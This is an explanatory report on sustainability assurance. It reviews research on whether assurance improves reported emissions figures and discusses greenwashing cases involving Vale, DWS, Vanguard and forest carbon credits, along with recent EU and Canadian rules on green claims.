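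The students were less confident when the disclosure had limited assurance (p = 0.003), but they trusted limited assurance more than the auditors did (p = 0.040). If the two groups agreed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The researchers found no significant gap between the groups when the disclosure had reasonable assurance. Whether the company had written its report for investors or for a wider audience made no significant difference.

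The auditors' ratings are a sensible benchmark, since auditors know how much work each level of assurance involves, but the researchers do not treat them as the correct answer. The evidence for a gap specific to limited assurance is modest. The test of whether the gap changed with the level of assurance gave p = 0.042, which is that low only because the researchers had predicted the direction and used a one-tailed test. KPMG helped to fund the study.

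A smaller experiment in Egypt raises more doubt about whether readers notice the assurance level at all. In *Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026), 87 business students read about a fictional renewable energy company. Each student saw a limited and then a reasonable assurance report, both from an audit firm or both from another kind of provider. The researchers had explained the levels beforehand, but 39 students (45%) could not identify the level they had been shown.

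The researchers excluded those 39 and analysed the other 48, who judged the company more favourably when it had reasonable assurance. The level of assurance mattered more to them than the type of firm, as they reacted better to reasonable assurance from a non-audit provider than to limited assurance from an audit firm (p = 0.011). However, every student saw the limited report first, so some of the improvement may come from the order or from students guessing what the researchers expected. Seeing two reports may also have caused some of the confusion about levels.

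Other research suggests that the format of the report matters too. In one experiment with combined reports, slight changes in wording led readers to think that limited assurance was the higher level.

The main results of both the American and the Egyptian studies come from participants who knew which level of assurance they were looking at. Bhaskar and colleagues asked participants to identify the level and made those who got it wrong try again, while the Egyptian researchers excluded anyone who answered wrongly. Investors who skim an annual report get no such check, so they probably confuse the levels more often than either study's main results suggest.

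## Whether assurance improved the reported figures

Outside researchers cannot compare a company's published emissions with the true figures, because only the company could have them. Published reports also do not show the errors that practitioners found and companies corrected before publication. Researchers have instead looked for indirect signs of error, such as later corrections or figures that seem implausible for a company's output. Their results mostly favour assurance of greenhouse gas figures, but it seems to achieve little when managers have a strong motive to report a low number.

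### What American companies bought

No central database recorded which companies bought assurance, so researchers first had to find out. *ESG assurance in the United States* (Gipper, Ross and Shi, 2025) examined more than 4,000 reports that S&P 500 companies issued between 2010 and 2020. For six environmental and five social measures, research assistants noted by hand whether anyone had checked the figure. The share of companies with an assured report rose from 16% to 46% over the decade. In 2020, 76% of companies published a report, and about three in five of those had some assurance.

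Companies differed in the measures they had assured, the level of assurance and the kind of firm they hired. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Explains the Rise of ESG Assurance?* (2024), a summary by one of the researchers, the vast majority chose limited assurance. Companies had more measures assured over time, but they disclosed new ones just as quickly, especially social ones, so the assured proportion stayed roughly constant in the second half of the decade.

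Companies were most likely to buy assurance if they had adopted a reporting framework such as GRI or SASB, or if their peers bought it. The characteristics that earlier research emphasised were only minor factors. Companies with assurance also had better ESG disclosure, higher ESG ratings and more institutional investors. These outcomes don't show that the figures were right, since a rating agency may give credit simply for having assurance.

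### Distance from a predicted figure

A company's emissions depend largely on what it makes and how much. Gipper, Sequeira and Shi (2024), in *Carbon Accounting Quality*, used this to measure accuracy without access to companies' files. They estimated each company's scope 1 and scope 2 emissions from its industry and production, then compared the estimates with the published figures. The further a figure was from its estimate, the lower the company's "carbon accounting quality".

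If the model predicted 68,000 tonnes for the boiler manufacturer, the draft figure of 64,000, which left out some gas invoices, would be 4,000 tonnes below the prediction. The corrected figure of 67,600 would be only 400 below, so the company's score would improve.

Gelfand (2024), in *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention*, reports that assured companies scored better on the researchers' measure of quality, by 26% for scope 1 and 34% for scope 2. These percentages describe scores on that measure, so they do not mean that a typical company's tonnage had been wrong by a quarter or a third. Assurance was also associated with better quality on two other measures, based on survey answers. The researchers conclude that practitioners exposed faults in companies' accounting systems, after which the companies omitted less and corrected errors in earlier years' figures.

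The main weakness is that a company's predicted emissions can differ from its true emissions. A manufacturer with unusually efficient furnaces would be far from the prediction even if its figures were accurate, while one that made up a typical number would score well. Practitioners also compare emissions with output, as in the limited engagement at the boiler manufacturer. They are therefore likely to question the same unusual figures that the model rates as poor, and some of the measured improvement could come from reported figures moving towards the industry norm.

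### Careful companies may buy more assurance

Companies that bought assurance voluntarily may have been better at counting emissions to begin with. This selection effect can produce a large difference between assured and unassured companies even if assurance did nothing to improve the figures.

Take 100 companies, half of them careful, with an average error of 5%, and half careless, with an average error of 15%. Most of the careful ones buy assurance and most of the careless ones do not:

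| | With assurance | Without assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies (5% error) | 40 | 10 |
| Careless companies (15% error) | 10 | 40 |
| Average error of the group | 7% | 13% |

The assured group's errors are about half as large, although in this example no practitioner has corrected anything.

Some of the results in *Carbon Accounting Quality* are difficult to explain by selection alone. The improvement appeared only in the scope that the practitioner had checked, but a company that was simply careful should have done well in both scopes, even if only one was assured. The association was also unrelated to the quality of companies' financial reporting, which would be expected to be higher at companies with generally careful accounting departments. The effect was stronger where the assurance was more thorough, but this is weaker evidence, because the most careful companies might also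 buy the most thorough checks.

Compulsory assurance offers a better test because careful companies cannot skew the results by volunteering. The researchers used mandates in Italy, France and Spain, and found that the same companies' carbon accounting improved after the law required assurance. However, other changes in the same years might have contributed. The EU also began to require large companies to publish environmental and social information, and the extra attention could have made them count more carefully even without assurance.

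### Higher emissions and fewer corrections

Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, found that companies with assurance reported higher emissions than similar companies without it, as we would expect if companies tend to leave emissions out. Their data covered 30,926 listed companies from 2016 to 2021. Most of the emissions figures were a data vendor's estimates, so the main comparison uses the 19,950 annual figures that companies reported themselves.

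Assured companies reported 13.7% more scope 1 emissions than unassured ones, and 9.5% more relative to the size of their business. The researchers adjusted for revenue, market value, number of employees, industry, country and year. They suggest that companies without assurance may have used favourable assumptions or left out important sources of emissions. If so, investors who prefer companies with low reported emissions will tend to penalise the more honest ones.

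The study compares different companies, however, and those that pollute more than others in their industry may face more pressure to have their figures checked. If so, their higher reported emissions would be real. A later version of the study, as summarised in a 2025 paper on restatements, partly addresses this objection by examining companies that obtained assurance for the first time, which also reported significantly higher emissions.

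Berg and his co-authors also followed emissions into the next year. Assured companies' scope 1 emissions fell by about 7.5% relative to those of unassured companies, and their emissions relative to size fell by 3.3%. Companies with ambitious targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative showed no significant reduction once the researchers allowed for assurance. They interpreted assurance as a signal that a company is serious about cutting emissions. Checking last year's emissions would not by itself reduce this year's, so much of this result probably reflects differences between the companies that choose assurance and those that don't.

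The findings that assured companies report higher emissions and that they are closer to the predicted figure are compatible. A company that would have reported 50,000 tonnes against a prediction of 68,000 might report 60,000 after a practitioner finds a missing site. Its reported emissions would be higher and its deviation from the prediction smaller.

Later corrections to reported figures are more direct evidence of error. Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues (2025), in *Emissions Restatements after the SEC’s Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures*, studied corrections to emissions figures after March 2021, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for views on climate disclosure. Companies could see that reporting might become compulsory, which would increase their risk of being sued over wrong figures. The sample included 439 public companies that answered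 CDP's questionnaire and 108 private ones, which the SEC does not oversee.

A restatement here means a change of at least 5% to a scope 1 figure that a company had already reported. In an average year before 2021, 2.6% of the public companies made one. From 2021 to 2023 the rate was 12.2%, while among private companies it rose only from 1.7% to 4.1%. The corrections went in both directions, and the typical upward one was about 22%. These figures cover only scope 1, which many people regard as the most reliable part of an inventory.

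After the SEC's request, the chance of a restatement rose by 10.4 percentage points among public companies that had no verification in 2020, and by about 4 points among those that had it. The difference came from upward corrections, which verified companies made less often and in smaller amounts. Downward corrections were about as common in both groups. Since an upward correction means the original figure was too low, the most likely explanation is that practitioners had already removed some of the understatements.

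Restatements are still ambiguous evidence, because a company has to find an error and admit it before anyone can count it. A company whose figures already have a clean conclusion may see less reason to look for errors, and the practitioner who signed the conclusion may be reluctant to reopen it. The public companies also chose whether to have their 2020 figures verified, so the verified and unverified groups may have differed in other ways. Comparison with the private companies helps to rule out a general trend towards more restatements, but it does not remove this possible selection bias.

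*Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions* (2023) tested whether the different breakdowns of emissions that oil and gas companies gave in CDP's questionnaire were consistent. It found "no convincing evidence" that assured companies did better, even when the assurance was of higher quality. However, practitioners usually give a conclusion on total emissions and may never have been hired to check the breakdowns. The finding fits the American evidence that assurance improves only the scope it covers.

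### After a climate scandal

A company has more reason than usual to report low emissions during a climate scandal. In *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) studied 896 public companies between 2012 and 2021 and identified 480 severe, widely reported controversies over their air pollution. They again compared reported direct emissions with a prediction based on production, and treated a figure below the prediction as underreporting.

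Companies underreported more often, and by larger amounts, in the four years after a controversy over carbon. There was little sign of this increase beforehand. Controversies over social matters or other environmental matters had no such effect.

Lower reported emissions after a scandal might also mean that the company had cleaned up, so the researchers looked for costly steps such as selling polluting assets, investing in cleaner technology or developing green patents. Underreporting was concentrated among companies that took none of these steps. It was also greater in companies with complicated subsidiaries, large outside shareholdings in those subsidiaries, or many emissions that were estimated rather than measured, all of which give managers more discretion. This is good circumstantial evidence of manipulation, but a company that cut its emissions cheaply, for example by repairing leaks,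 would still appear to be underreporting.

Companies were more likely to buy assurance after a controversy, but the assurance reduced underreporting only when the board also oversaw climate matters. The companies with the strongest motive to mislead were buying more assurance, which is the reverse of the usual selection effect. A new assurance report can therefore be a poor sign of reliability soon after a controversy.

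The rules for measuring emissions help explain why the practitioners made so little difference. A practitioner who finds missing invoices can insist on a correction, but cannot object to a boundary that the GHG Protocol permits. Assurance can therefore remove mistakes, but managers can still choose the permitted method that gives the lowest number.

The researchers found a similar pattern in how companies recalculated past emissions, which the Protocol requires after both significant mergers and significant sales of businesses. Companies were more likely to restate earlier years when they had merged, since raising the earlier figures hides the growth in emissions. They were less likely to do so when they had sold businesses, since leaving the earlier figures unchanged makes the sale look like a cut in emissions.

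In the study of restatements, companies with board oversight in 2020 were also much less likely to correct their figures upwards later. The study measured board oversight by a company's answer to a single question from CDP. Companies with board oversight may have been more serious about their figures in other ways too, so neither study shows that appointing a board committee would solve the problem.

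In Foster School of Business' *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers*, two of the researchers point to a conflict of interest, since the managers who want a low figure are often the ones who hire the verifier. Shawn Shi, one of the two researchers, also recommends routine inspections by regulators or enforcement against material misreporting.

### Who decides what gets checked

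Critics raised this conflict of interest long before there was much data. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often examine an organisation's control systems instead of its activities, and so can reassure people without revealing much about what the organisation does. O'Dwyer and Owen were similarly sceptical in *Assurance statement practice in environmental, social and sustainability reporting* (2005). They analysed the assurance statements in reports shortlisted for a 2002 award, which should have been among the better ones, and questioned how independent the assurance could be when managers controlled so much of it.

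This criticism is usually called managerial capture. The company decides whether to buy assurance, whom to hire, which figures to have assured and at what level. Smith, Haniffa and Fairbrass (2011), in *A conceptual framework for investigating 'capture' in corporate sustainability reporting assurance*, note that critics accuse both managers and assurance providers of capturing what should be an exercise in public accountability.

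Olivier Boiral's *Sustainability reports as simulacra?* (2013) compared 23 reports by energy and mining companies, all of which had GRI's top grades, with outside information about the same companies. The reports omitted about 90% of the significant negative events he found. Checking the accuracy of published numbers would not reveal such omissions unless the practitioner also had to consider whether the report was complete.

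Large British companies still had wide control over which figures were assured in 2020 and 2021. Oxford researchers writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review examined the reports of FTSE 100 companies, 73 of which had obtained assurance. The housebuilder Taylor Wimpey published nearly 100 non-financial measures and had three of them assured: scope 1 emissions, scope 2 emissions and energy data. The credit reporting company Experian spread its measures over 11 pages and marked the four that PwC had checked with a small superscript "A". The investment company 3i wrote in its 2020 and 2021 reports that it had reasonable assurance on its emissions, although the verifier had given only limited assurance in its 2020 letter. 3i corrected the error in 2022.

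The researchers chose these cases to illustrate problems, so they do not show how common each problem was. Some of the problems were less serious than others. It is sensible to check a housebuilder's emissions and energy use first, and both Taylor Wimpey and Experian disclosed which figures the assurance covered. The researchers also praised the chemicals company Johnson Matthey for hiring an outside consultant to identify which measures mattered to its stakeholders.

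Companies' carbon figures moved closer to predictions after governments made assurance compulsory, and verified companies later had fewer understatements to correct. Practitioners evidently found real errors even though the companies chose and paid them. This evidence contradicts the view that companies had completely captured practitioners and reduced assurance to a ritual.

The data fit a narrower version of the critique much better. Assurance improved the figures within its scope and had no detectable effect on the others, so a manager who chooses the scope also chooses which figures improve. After scandals, when managers had the most reason to control the result, assurance alone did not restrain them. Reputation gives a practitioner little reason to resist a low figure that the rules allow, because nobody can later show that the conclusion was wrong. This weakens the defence that practitioners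 depend on their reputations for honesty. *Sustainability Assurance* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2025) analyses them as gatekeepers who put their reputations behind their clients' claims.

The statistical studies are also biased in favour of assurance, because nearly all of them measure emissions, which have a unit and can be predicted from a company's output. How well a mining company treats its neighbours cannot be predicted in a comparable way, and critics such as Boiral found the largest omissions on subjects of this kind.

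### Accountants and other verifiers

The Center for Audit Quality (2022) told the SEC that research showed assurance by a public company auditor protected investors better than assurance by other providers. Because the Center represents American audit firms, it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

The American evidence does not suggest that accurate emissions figures require an accountant. Accounting firms assured fewer than 20% of the S&P 500 reports in 2020, and environmental engineers and consultants assured most of the rest, so the scope 1 and scope 2 figures improved in a market that accountants did not dominate. Engineers may well be better at finding an unrecorded gas meter. The evidence is indirect, however, because an average over the whole market does not show which kind of firm improved the figures more.

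Accountants do better in a study of decoupling, the gap between companies' words and their performance. Braam, Habermann and Drissen (2025), in *CSR Decoupling and Assurance of CSR Reports*, examined listed companies from several countries. The gap was significantly smaller where companies had reasonable assurance together with either a broad scope or a provider from the audit profession. The researchers conclude that reasonable assurance is necessary but not enough, and that assurance meeting only the minimum standards is mainly symbolic.

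That conclusion seems harsher than the carbon studies justify, since they found gains in a market where most assurance was limited. The difference may lie in what the researchers measured. A practitioner can find a wrong tonnage by comparing gas bills with output for a few hours, but has to examine much more of the company to judge whether a whole report gives a fair picture. Performance is also harder to measure than fuel, as the disagreement among ESG rating agencies shows, so any estimate of the gap between a company's words and its performance depends heavily on how the researchers score each.

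Selection is a serious problem here too. A company that pays for reasonable assurance over most of its report is probably more committed than one that buys limited assurance on a single tonnage figure, and it may have had a smaller gap before assurance began. The effects of scope and provider are also hard to separate, because accountancy firms tend to cover more topics than their competitors. No study has yet randomly assigned similar companies to accountants and engineers and compared the errors each group found.

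Few companies buy the combinations that Braam and his colleagues found effective. WBCSD (2025), a global business association, reviewed company reports and found that 83% had only limited assurance, 16% combined limited and reasonable assurance, and 1% had only reasonable assurance.

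## How greenwashing came to light

Greenwashing means making environmental or social claims that mislead people about a company or its products. Most green claims don't include an emissions figure that can be tested, so regulators' cases and court rulings reveal more about greenwashing than statistical studies do. Four well-documented examples concern a Brazilian miner's dams, a German asset manager's investment process, an Australian bond fund and credits for protecting forests. No assurance practitioner's published conclusion revealed the problem in any of these cases.

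### Three ways past the practitioner

The boiler manufacturer could mislead the public in three ways without a practitioner stopping it:

- Nobody assures the claim. The manufacturer advertises "climate-friendly boilers", and no practitioner ever examines the phrase.
- The misleading part lies outside the scope. The manufacturer prints a clean conclusion on its scope 1 and 2 emissions next to a false statement about how little gas its boilers use.
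- The practitioner checks the claim correctly against a faulty criterion. The manufacturer calls its factories carbon neutral because it paid other people to cut emissions by 64,000 tonnes. The practitioner confirms the payment, but the criterion does not ask whether those people cut anything.

Compulsory assurance could catch the advertisement, and a wider scope could catch the statement about gas use. Neither would help with the claim that the factories were carbon-neutral, because the problem there is the criterion. Until it changes, extra checking only makes a bad claim look more credible.

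### Vale's dams

In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. According to the SEC (2022), Vale had assured investors in its sustainability reports and other filings that it followed the "strictest international practices" in evaluating dam safety and that all its dams had certificates of stability.

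The claim about certificates was literally true, but the SEC alleged that the certificates were worthless as evidence. It accused Vale of manipulating several safety audits from 2016 onwards and obtaining fraudulent certificates, although the company had known for years that the Brumadinho dam did not meet internationally recognised standards. According to NYU School of Law's summary of the allegations, Vale also removed auditors who threatened its ability to obtain the certificates.

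The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, issued the certificate for the Brumadinho dam. Five people who lost close relatives and two human rights and aid organisations filed complaints with prosecutors in Munich. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The safety business*, they accuse TÜV SÜD of failing to stop its subsidiary from issuing the certificate despite obvious risks.

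Outside firms also verified Vale's sustainability reports. The certification company Bureau Veritas verified the 2016 report, according to Vale, and its competitor SGS verified the next one. Vale's *Sustainability Report 2017* followed the GRI standards at their most extensive level of disclosure. Its 11 priority topics included mineral waste and the safety of local communities. To choose those topics, Vale consulted outside consultants, investors, international organisations and its own managers. Its account of the process does not mention people who lived near its dams.

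A verifier could have compared the report's 100% claim with the certificates and found that they matched. Checking whether the dams were stable would have required engineers, drilling records and a new calculation, which is a different job from verifying a sustainability report. The case is therefore closest to those in which the misleading part fell outside the verifier's scope. But it is worse than an ordinary gap in scope, because the company had allegedly corrupted the evidence that anyone checking the claim would have relied on.

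The collapse exposed the problem and wiped more than $4 billion off Vale's market value. The SEC sued in April 2022, with help from Brazilian prosecutors and Brazil's securities regulator, alleging that Vale had misled investors while raising more than $1 billion in American debt markets. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over 'False and Misleading' Claims* (2022) reports that Vale denied the allegations. Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle in March 2023, so the case never went to trial.

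### DWS and its investment process

In 2021 Desiree Fixler, the former head of sustainability at DWS, the asset manager controlled by Deutsche Bank, publicly accused the firm of exaggerating how much of the money it managed was invested using ESG information. Regulators in the United States and Germany investigated.

DWS claimed that its staff followed a set process for considering ESG factors when choosing investments, a practice fund managers call ESG integration. The criterion for judging this claim was the company's own policy. In September 2023, the SEC brought a case against DWS's American subsidiary. It found that the subsidiary had made material misstatements about ESG integration and, according to NYU School of Law's summary of the order, had not adopted and implemented policies reasonably designed to prevent them.

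The subsidiary paid $19 million for this. The $25 million in the title of the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) also covers a separate case about money laundering controls. In earlier settlements with investment advisers over ESG procedures, BNY paid $1.5 million and Goldman Sachs paid $4 million, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC continues to focus on ESG*.

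In its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements*, DWS stressed that the SEC's order identified no misstatements in its financial disclosures or fund prospectuses and no intent to defraud. The order also did not find that staff had ignored ESG factors, only that the DWS subsidiary could not show that staff had consistently documented their use of them.

This reading of the order is fair, but it does little to defend the claim. DWS had told clients that it followed a consistent process, and without records neither the clients nor the company could know whether it did. A practitioner asked to assure the claim would also have lacked evidence, and would have had to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. No assurance of the process played a part in the case, so DWS belongs with the unassured claims.

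German prosecutors went further in April 2025 and fined DWS €25 million over advertising that called the firm a leader in ESG and described ESG as part of its DNA. DWS accepted the fine and acknowledged that its marketing had sometimes been too exuberant. No criteria exist for testing such phrases, so a practitioner would have had to decline an engagement to assure them.

### Vanguard's ethical bond fund

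Vanguard, a large American fund manager, told Australian investors in its Ethically Conscious Global Aggregate Bond Index Fund that the fund excluded bonds from issuers with significant business in certain industries, including fossil fuels. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Greenwashing action leads to $12.9m fine*, a judge found that nearly 75% of the fund's securities had not been researched or screened.

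The fund followed a bond index whose provider had not screened all the issuers, so comparing the fund's holdings with the index would have revealed nothing wrong. The index could have excluded every company that the researchers had flagged and still included issuers they had never researched. As with the manufacturer's missing gas invoices, finding the error required starting from the complete list, in this case all the bonds, and checking which issuers had a research file.

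Vanguard discovered the problem itself and reported it to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which took the company to court. Vanguard admitted making false or misleading statements at a hearing in March 2024, and the Federal Court ruled against it later that month (ASIC, 2024). In September the court ordered it to pay A$12.9 million, which ASIC called the highest penalty yet for greenwashing.

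ASIC had asked for a penalty of A$21.6 million. Ashurst's *Federal Court approves ASIC's second civil penalty of $12.9 million* reports that the court reduced the penalty by 25% for cooperation, which implies a starting point of about A$17.2 million. The discount gives other fund managers a reason to come forward but weakens the deterrent.

Nobody had assured this claim either. It would have been much easier to assure than DWS's, because an exclusion rule is specific and the bonds can be counted. Vanguard had a precise criterion, but its published description overstated the screening.

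### Forest carbon credits

Carbon credits differ from the other cases because projects must be checked before credits are issued. Each credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the air or removed from it, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Verra, the largest registry in the voluntary market, sets rules for projects and issues credits, but only after an approved auditor has checked the project.

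A forest project earns credits for preventing deforestation, so its developer has to estimate how much forest would have disappeared without it. Suppose the developer predicts that loggers would have cleared 1,000 hectares, and satellite images show that they cleared 200. If each hectare stores 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide and each tonne earns one credit, the project earns 800 × 400, or 320,000 credits. Researchers later find that similar unprotected forests nearby lost only 300 hectares. The project then saved about 100 hectares, or 40,000 tonnes, so the other 280,000 credits represent no benefit to the climate.

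The auditor can check the satellite images, the carbon in the trees and the multiplication, but nobody can observe the 1,000 hectares, because they are an estimate of what would have happened without the project. The law professor Cary Coglianese and the former US environmental official Cynthia Giles, quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*, point out that no measurement can prove that a project is "additional", meaning that the savings would not have happened without it. Auditors instead have to judge whether the developer's assumptions are credible.

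Coglianese and Giles studied 95 Verra projects that earlier research had identified as significantly overstating their benefits. They found that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, published in *Science*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) write that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions.

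The 64% figure does not show that most auditors were careless. If every auditor had validated 20 projects, and one project in 20 was badly overstated, 64% of auditors would have passed at least one bad project by chance alone. The figure does show that the failures extended beyond a few bad firms, as one would expect if the fault lay in rules and incentives that all auditors shared.

The incentives to count carbon credits accurately are unusually poor. Drilled quotes the researchers' point that sellers, buyers and registries all gain when projects claim more credits, and that projects choose and pay their own auditors. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but shareholders at least want accurate accounts. A company that buys credits to call itself carbon neutral gets the same advertising from an exaggerated tonne as from a real one, and usually pays less for the exaggerated one.

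Rating agencies now grade credits on a sliding scale of risk, which suits an uncertain baseline better than an auditor's pass or fail. Defenders of the market argue that buyers therefore no longer depend on the auditor's verdict. But ratings help only buyers who care about quality, and raters, like auditors, have to estimate deforestation that no one can observe. Giles is still not persuaded that auditors can provide assurance of what credits are worth, and cites 20 years of experience with offset projects.

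Most of these failures were cases of claims checked against a faulty criterion, because the rules gave developers too much freedom in predicting deforestation. Some auditors may also have applied sound rules badly. The study of the 95 projects cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because it started with projects whose results were already known to be wrong.

### Who found the problems

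| Case | Criterion | Outside check | Who or what exposed it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vale | Dam safety standards and stability certificates | Verified sustainability reports; engineers' certificates, allegedly fraudulent | The collapse | Misleading part outside the scope |
| DWS | Its own ESG policy | None on the process | A former executive | Never assured |
| Vanguard | Its published exclusions | None on the screening | Vanguard itself | Never assured |
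| Forest credits | Registry rules on baselines | Approved auditors | Academic researchers | Faulty criterion |

The level of assurance made little difference in these cases. Reasonable assurance on Vale's sustainability report would probably have meant a closer look at the certificates, which might have raised suspicions, but the verifier would still have lacked a dam engineer's expertise. For the forest credits, more evidence about the trees would not have made the predicted deforestation any less doubtful.

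Four cases cannot show how often assurance fails. They are also skewed towards large companies and listed securities, where regulators have strong powers. Surveys that sample ordinary advertising give a better idea of how common misleading claims are.

### Sweeps of green claims

The European Commission's 2020 study assessed 150 environmental claims about a wide range of products sold in the EU. It found that 53% gave vague, misleading or unfounded information and 40% had no supporting evidence. Curation's *EU greenwashing legislation at risk of abandonment* notes that the Commission proposed a law on green claims after these findings.

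National consumer authorities then carried out a "sweep", a coordinated search of websites, and the Commission published the results in January 2021. The authorities examined 344 seemingly dubious claims in detail and had reason to believe that 42% were exaggerated, false or deceptive. In 59% of cases the company offered no easily accessible evidence for its claim. An international network of consumer authorities also carried out a sweep of nearly 500 websites worldwide and found that about 40% seemed to use potentially misleading tactics.

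These percentages measure different things. The authorities in the 344-claim sweep chose claims that already looked suspicious, so 42% overstates the problem among all claims. The network's percentage is a share of websites, some of which made many claims. None of the sweeps established that a company had broken the law, and a company without evidence on its website might have had some in its files. The 2020 study is the most useful of the three for judging how common weak claims are, though 150 claims is a small sample.

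Packaging Gateway's *EU green claims law shelved amid political backlash* cites campaign groups' figure that up to 76% of products in the EU carry an explicit or implicit green claim. Assurance of sustainability reports covers few of these claims, because a practitioner who checks a company's emissions figures does not normally check its product labels.

Financial regulators instead count the cases they act on. The Australian consumer group Choice reports that ASIC intervened in 47 greenwashing cases in the 15 months to June 2024. Few of these resembled the case against Vanguard, and some only required a company to correct its marketing. The count also reflects ASIC's priorities more than the amount of greenwashing.

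### What EU law now bans

The EU planned two laws on misleading green claims, one to ban the worst practices and the other to tell companies how to prove their claims. Only the first, the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, has become law. It has applied since 27 September 2026 and bans several kinds of claim to consumers.

A company may not use generic words such as "eco-friendly" or "green" unless it can show recognised excellent environmental performance, for example through the EU's official Ecolabel. Legal 500's *The Green Claims Directive Is Dead* (2026) contrasts "climate-friendly packaging", which is banned, with "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources", which is specific enough to fall outside the ban. Lufthansa has renamed its "Green Fare" the "Impact Fare".

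The law also stops companies from using offsets to claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate. Companies can no longer advertise "climate neutral" flights or "CO2 neutral certified" coffee on that basis, however good the credits are, but they can still publicise their investments in carbon projects. In effect, the EU has banned these product claims instead of trying to fix the criterion behind them.

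Sustainability labels must also come from a public authority or a certification scheme with third-party verification. Claims about future performance need a detailed, realistic plan that an independent expert regularly verifies, according to Jones Day's *EU Commission Abandons Plans For The Green Claims Directive* (2026). The brewery could no longer promise consumers "net zero by 2040" without such a plan.

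The ban on generic claims also weakens one defence of company-written criteria, that readers can look up the definition. To advertise "sustainable barley", the brewery has to explain the term clearly and prominently in the same advertisement. But the law governs what companies tell consumers, so it would not have applied to the sustainability reports in which Vale told investors about its dams.

### The missing half

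The second law, the Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023, would have supplied much of what these cases lacked. It would have required companies to support voluntary environmental claims with recognised scientific evidence, consider a product's impacts over its whole life, and have the claims independently verified. Loyens & Loeff's *Green Claims Directive Set To Be Withdrawn, But Anti-greenwashing Rules Remain* (2026) describes it as the detailed framework behind the general bans.

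On 20 June 2025, three days before the expected final negotiating meeting, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the text could burden around 30 million micro-enterprises. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, had also called the proposal too complex and demanded its withdrawal.

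By 23 June the Commission had softened its position. It would keep the proposal if Parliament and the governments excluded micro-enterprises, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not withdraw Green Claims Directive if micro-enterprises are excluded*. But the governments no longer had an agreed negotiating position, and the meeting did not take place. After that, no one worked on the proposal for more than a year.

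On 4 November 2026 the Commission listed the proposal among those it intends to withdraw within six months, because it saw little chance that enough governments would support it. The proposal remains formally pending until the Commission completes the withdrawal, but nobody expects it to be revived.

Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, had pointed out in August that companies would face a ban on unfounded claims without a clear way of proving true ones. The packaging maker's renewable energy claim, for example, could be true if the company matched solar certificates to its consumption over a year and false if it had to match them by the hour. The September rules do not specify which method to use, so a company may get different answers from authorities in different countries. The Commission gave this risk as a reason for proposing the second law.

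There is a reasonable case for stopping at the bans, which are cheap to apply, don't need many verifiers, and catch the vague words that made up much of what the sweeps found. Requiring verification of every claim would have cost a small soap maker far more, relative to sales, than a multinational. But the exemption for micro-enterprises would have met most of that objection, and the remaining companies would have gained a method they could point to when challenged.

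Enforcement is uneven so far. Some member states had not written the September rules into national law by late November, according to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026). On 11 November the Commission proposed a regulation that would keep the same bans and apply directly in every member state. Together with a companion proposal, it would let the Commission investigate large companies over widespread breaches and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package*. Parliament and the governments still have to agree, and neither proposal would supply the missing method.

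### Canada's unnamed methodology

Canada added a criterion for environmental claims to its law and later removed it. A June 2024 amendment to the Competition Act required companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". From June 2025, private parties such as campaign groups could bring cases to the Competition Tribunal under the new rule.

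Parliament did not define "internationally recognized methodology", and guidelines from the Competition Bureau, which enforces the law, did not settle what it meant, according to Blakes' *Federal government proposes revisions to recently enacted greenwashing provisions*. The GHG Protocol was an obvious candidate for calculating an emissions tonnage, despite the choices it leaves open. It was unclear whether any method would qualify for a statement such as "we are restoring nature around our mines".

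Companies struggled to interpret the test. The law firm Lawson Lundell reports that some reconsidered their claims and others scaled back green initiatives. The law was meant to make companies remove claims they could not support, but companies do harm when they drop useful projects for fear of describing them. Most published accounts come from law firms that advise businesses, and they include no figures on how many companies reacted in either way.

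Many lawsuits had been predicted, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *Bill C-15 proposes amendments to Competition Act* noted in November 2025 that no private greenwashing case had yet reached the Tribunal. The government still changed the rule through Bill C-15, which became law on 26 March 2026. According to Osler, the bill removed the reference to an internationally recognised methodology and the right of private parties to bring cases under that provision.

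Claims about a business must still have "adequate and proper substantiation". Gowling WLG's *Environmental Claims and Greenwashing* adds that private parties can still challenge them under the broader ban on misleading statements. A Canadian company may now rely on a method without international recognition, including one it devised itself, and the Competition Bureau and Competition Tribunal must decide case by case whether the method is good enough.

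## What the ISSB and EU reporting standards settled

Consumer law in Europe and Canada still prescribes no method for proving a green claim. Company reports have had firmer criteria since 2023, when the ISSB and the European Union each issued a full set of reporting standards. A practitioner may presume that both sets are suitable, but still has to determine how much they leave to the company's judgement.

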